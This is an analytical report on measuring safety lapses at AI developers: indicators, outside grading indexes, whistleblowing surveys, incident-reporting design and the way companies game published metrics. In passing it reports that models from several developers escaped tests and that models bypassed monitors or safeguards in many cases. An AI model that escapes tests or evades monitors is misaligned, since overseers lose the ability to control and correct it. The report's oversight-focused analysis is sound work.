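A developer could count the open networks in its old tests from existing records. Most of the conditions that might predict lapses leave similar records, such as release calendars, staff lists and the dates on review documents. Outsiders can see very few of these records, so they rely mostly on what companies choose to publish and what staff are willing to tell them.

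### What to count

| Condition or conduct | Indicator | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Days between the final version of a model and the decision to release it | The company, or outside testers who know when they received that version |
| Production pressure | Share of required reviews finished before launch | The company, or an auditor who can see its review documents |
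| Decentralised responsibility | Share of test environments with a named owner | The company, or the contractor that runs the environments |
| Turnover | Median time that reviewers have spent on their team | The company, or outsiders (roughly) from professional profiles online |
| Weak oversight | Number of releases that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped | The review panel or the board |
| Staff silence | Share of safety concerns that received a written answer | Whoever runs the reporting channel, or the board |
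| Non-disclosure | Days from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to notice | The company and the affected party together |

Each indicator needs a precise definition. "Before launch", for example, could mean before the public gets a model or before the company's own staff do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI said that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after a period of broad use inside the company. An auditor would record those tests as on time for the public release but late for the internal one.

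The time from incident to notice needs two figures, one for discovery and one for disclosure, because delays in each have different causes. A single figure of 83 days for the Medicare breach wouldn't show that OpenAI was unaware of the breach for much of that time.

The median describes a typical reviewer's tenure better than the average does. A team with two members who joined ten years ago and eight who joined six months ago has an average tenure of 2.4 years but a median of six months.

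The number of stopped releases is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Zero could mean that reviewers have no power or that teams fix every problem before the review. Knowing how often reviewers asked for changes and how often they got them would help.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the best-known comparison of developers. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff gathered public documents and news reports up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged their grades.

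| Company | Overall grade (score) | Governance and accountability | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C− | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4.7 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 |

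The experts graded the companies before OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, so hindsight can't have influenced the grades. The incidents are a poor check on the grades, because they would make the highest-graded companies look the least safe. The four companies with the highest grades are the same four whose models are known to have escaped. Those companies also have some of the most capable models, and they may test more and disclose more than the others, which is the detection bias described earlier.

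The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about them. It also has to assume that official statements are true. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't answer the institute's survey, so part of its fall may be due to not answering. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company answered the survey, and another records whether it endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the institute, to prohibit superintelligence. Neither is much evidence of whether staff follow safety rules.

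The experts could also weight the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts agreed on Anthropic's B for governance or whether it is an average of an A and a C.

#### Policies and practice

The index is more detailed on whistleblowing. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria and gave no credit where it found no information. OpenAI got full marks for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, while Anthropic got zero for both. These promises matter because staff who expect no answer may not report anything.

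All nine companies scored zero for measuring whether their whistleblowing systems work. The institute looked for regular figures on the outcomes of reports, how long investigations took, retaliation, and whether the people who reported were satisfied, but found none. Those figures would come closest to measuring the share of concerns answered.

Meta's case shows that a good policy isn't enough. Meta scored 4.7, well above the five companies ranked below it, but the experts marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

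The survey's most useful question for measuring lapses was whether the company had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai said they had. Google said it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" after the tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. The answer printed for OpenAI repeats Google's word for word, including the names of Google's models, so it must be a mistake.

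Google's changes may well have been harmless, but its candid answer looks worse than one from a company that hadn't checked. An auditor could determine whether any company released the same model it tested by comparing the two models' identifiers.

Google said it had fully implemented its safety framework, Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented theirs, and OpenAI said it was still implementing its own. Nobody outside the companies checked these claims, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was behind the others or applied a stricter standard to itself.

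#### Have developers kept their promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept their commitments to the American government, using only what the companies had disclosed. The average score was a little over half. Eleven companies got zero for protecting their models' weights, but some of them may have protected the weights without disclosing it, since companies have good reason not to publish details of their security.

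The previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, announced in Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also relied largely on public evidence. Independent reviewers could do better if a company let them see its calendars and logs, because they could then collect nearly every indicator in the first table. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its researchers' work on how such reviewers could check whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

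The gap between published evidence and practice is probably widest for systems that only staff use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say internal safeguards have many times not been deployed. This is a serious claim, but it doesn't include a rate. Estimating one would require listing every internal system that should have had a safeguard and checking how many did.

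A company's description of its internal safeguards can be accurate but leave out the important cases. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitored all "standard internal coding agent deployments". That phrase may not cover cybersecurity tests such as the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack. A survey question about which systems nobody monitors would have been more useful.

Published plans are easier to grade than monitoring, but the grades can be misleading. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' published plans for containing a model that acts against its maker. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, largely because it had paused work and described the steps it took. It had more to describe partly because it had had a serious incident. A developer with a good plan and no incidents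 might have scored lower because it had never had to describe its response to one.

### Asking the staff

Documents reveal little about what staff believe happens to people who object. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70% of staff agreeing in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The evidence it lists for the nine companies includes no such survey.

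The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI workers who want to raise concerns, is trying to fill part of this gap. AIWI and Coventry University have invited staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey. The survey covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how their company assesses concerns, and which channels they could use. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

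Anonymity makes it harder to know who is answering. AIWI includes questions about details that only employees should know, and looks for contradictory answers. It also lets people skip any question, including the one about their employer, which protects staff at a company with a small safety team, where a job title and a start date could identify someone. But if many people leave out their employer, the survey can describe the industry but can't show whether fear is more common at some companies than others.

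AIWI doesn't intend to compare companies, and tells staff that their answers will neither help nor hurt their employer. This should make the answers more honest, but the survey then can't test whether companies with a poor climate have more lapses. Researchers could test this privately by linking each team's answers to its later record of lapses, without publishing a ranking.

People who volunteer for a survey may also differ from those who don't. If 30% of a company's staff respond and 70% of those respondents say they feel safe raising concerns, only 21% of all staff have said so. Those who didn't respond might feel the same way, or they might be too afraid to answer.

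The interviews available so far suggest that the problem is real but don't show how common it is. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many current and former insiders didn't know about, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences" instead of dismissal, and another found it uncomfortable even to ask how the system worked. Publishing the policies would help if asking feels risky, because staff could read them without telling anyone. AIWI rates companies on whether they publish their policies, but says the ratings don't cover whether the systems work.

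In a larger survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about the technology's opportunities and risks. Such surveys don't measure a company's safety climate, because researchers' views about AI don't show whether they feel safe criticising their employer.

### What an incident report should record

Comparing safety climate with lapses requires good records of the lapses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) studied how nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, railways and healthcare, collect reports of accidents and near-accidents. They identified seven choices that designers of such systems have to make.

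- What the system is for, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable.
- Who sends reports and who receives them.
- Whether the reports concern safety, security or people's rights.
- Whether they cover only harm, or also *near misses* (events that could have caused harm but didn't) and hazards.
- Whether reporting is compulsory.
- Who learns the reporter's identity.
- What the recipient does with a report.

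Near misses are especially useful because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A system that collected only cases of harm would have missed that 82%, leaving researchers far less data for testing what predicts incidents.

To test the conditions discussed here, an incident report would also need to say when the incident began, when staff found it and when the company told those affected. It should name the model version, the team responsible for the environment and any required review left unfinished. The reporting system would also need the number of tests in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic gave this number for its review of old tests, but most published accounts of incidents don't.

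A reporting system's purpose affects what people will report. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because people are less willing to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The US aviation regulator solved this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator mostly can't use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since the 1970s.

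A similar system for American railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Most AI developers could easily stay out too, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Wei and Heim also point out that labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

They suggest that a law could require a short report soon after a serious incident is discovered and let the company add details later. A company that didn't yet understand an incident would then have no reason to delay its report, as OpenAI seems to have done over the Medicare breach.

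Deciding which minor incidents to include is much harder. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), which relays an Axios report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models bypassed monitors or other safeguards, and that most of the results aren't public. None is known to have caused tangible harm, and the companies deliberately provoke this kind of behaviour in safety tests. A regulator that received a full report on every case would have little time for the important ones. It could instead ask for a monthly count and full reports on a random sample, which would also make it harder for a company to send only its least embarrassing cases.

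### How much does a warning sign tell us?

Even when a good indicator appears, a lapse may still be unlikely. Suppose that 20% of 500 three-month periods at various AI developers include a serious lapse, and that a warning sign, such as reviews left unfinished at launch, appears in 60% of the periods with a lapse and 30% of the rest. The sign would then appear in 180 periods, of which only 60 include a lapse.

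| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters with a serious lapse | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Quarters without one | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 180 | 320 | 500 |

The sign is twice as common in quarters with a lapse as in quarters without one, but only 60 of the 180 quarters in which it appears contain a lapse. Seeing it therefore raises the probability of a lapse from 20% to 33%. Two-thirds of warnings are false alarms, because quarters without a lapse are much more common. If the sign is absent, the probability of a lapse is still 12.5%.

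A 33% chance justifies spending an afternoon reading the test logs, but a company would rarely cancel a launch because of it.

Suppose a second sign, such as a team in which most reviewers are new, has the same rates. If the signs are *independent*, meaning that one sign doesn't change how likely the other is, either among quarters with a lapse or among quarters without one, the second sign will appear in 60% of the 60 lapse quarters that had the first sign, which is 36. It will also appear in 30% of the 120 quarters that had the first sign but no lapse, which is also 36. When both signs appear, the probability of a lapse is 36 out of 72, or 50%.

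The odds of a lapse start at 1 to 4. Each independent sign is twice as common before a lapse as otherwise, so it doubles the odds. Seeing one sign raises them to 1 to 2, and seeing both raises them to 1 to 1.

Real warning signs are seldom independent. If a company brings a launch forward by a month, its staff might both leave reviews unfinished and put newcomers on the review team, so the two signs would share a cause. Suppose that, among quarters with the first sign, the second appears in 80% of those with a lapse and 65% of those without one. Both signs would then appear in 48 quarters with a lapse and 78 without one, and the probability of a lapse would be 38%, barely more than the 33% with one sign. If the two signs always appeared together, the probability would stay at 33%.

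The escapes of 2026 weren't all independent, because several involved the same contractor, Irregular. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece by a technology executive, argues that the disclosures weren't independent either, because one company's announcement put pressure on the others to make theirs.

Nobody knows the real rates for any of these indicators at AI developers. Researchers who followed eight developers for two years would have 64 quarters of data, with lapses in about 13 of them if the assumed rate of 20% held. Even if the quarters were independent, the researchers would have only about an even chance of detecting any link between lapses and an indicator present in 60% of quarters with a lapse and 30% of those without.

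### What companies do once a number is public

An indicator can stop working once a company knows that outsiders will use it to judge the company. A company could easily improve its result on every measure in the first table without making anyone safer. It could declare a model final three weeks early and call the later changes minor. It could put one person's name on 200 test environments, or send the same written reply to every concern. If outsiders rewarded companies for stopping releases, executives could propose a launch date they never meant to keep and then announce a delay for safety.

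Wei and Heim describe similar behaviour in other industries. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. When the road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, carmakers gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for a problem it had said was not a safety issue.

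Wei and Heim warn that a company may also keep fewer records if it expects them to turn up in court. If a developer stopped recording who had asked for a delay, it would have fewer embarrassing documents, but an auditor would have no way to tell whether people had stopped asking or the developer had stopped recording their requests.

Honest companies also have a reason to be vague. ZURB relays a lawyer's warning that a developer could face a deceptive marketing claim if it breaks a very specific promise. Promising testers "adequate time" is much safer for the company than promising them 21 days, but nobody can measure whether the company has kept the vaguer promise.

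A company that volunteers a number can stop publishing it if it becomes too inconvenient. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that developers would easily discard their safety policies for the same reason. A legal duty would keep companies publishing, but it would also give them a stronger reason to manipulate the figures.

Random checks make manipulation harder. An auditor could choose five releases after the quarter had ended, compare the tested models with the released ones, and ask the named owners what they had checked. A company could still prepare for such an audit, but it would have to prepare every release, which might be harder than doing the tests properly.
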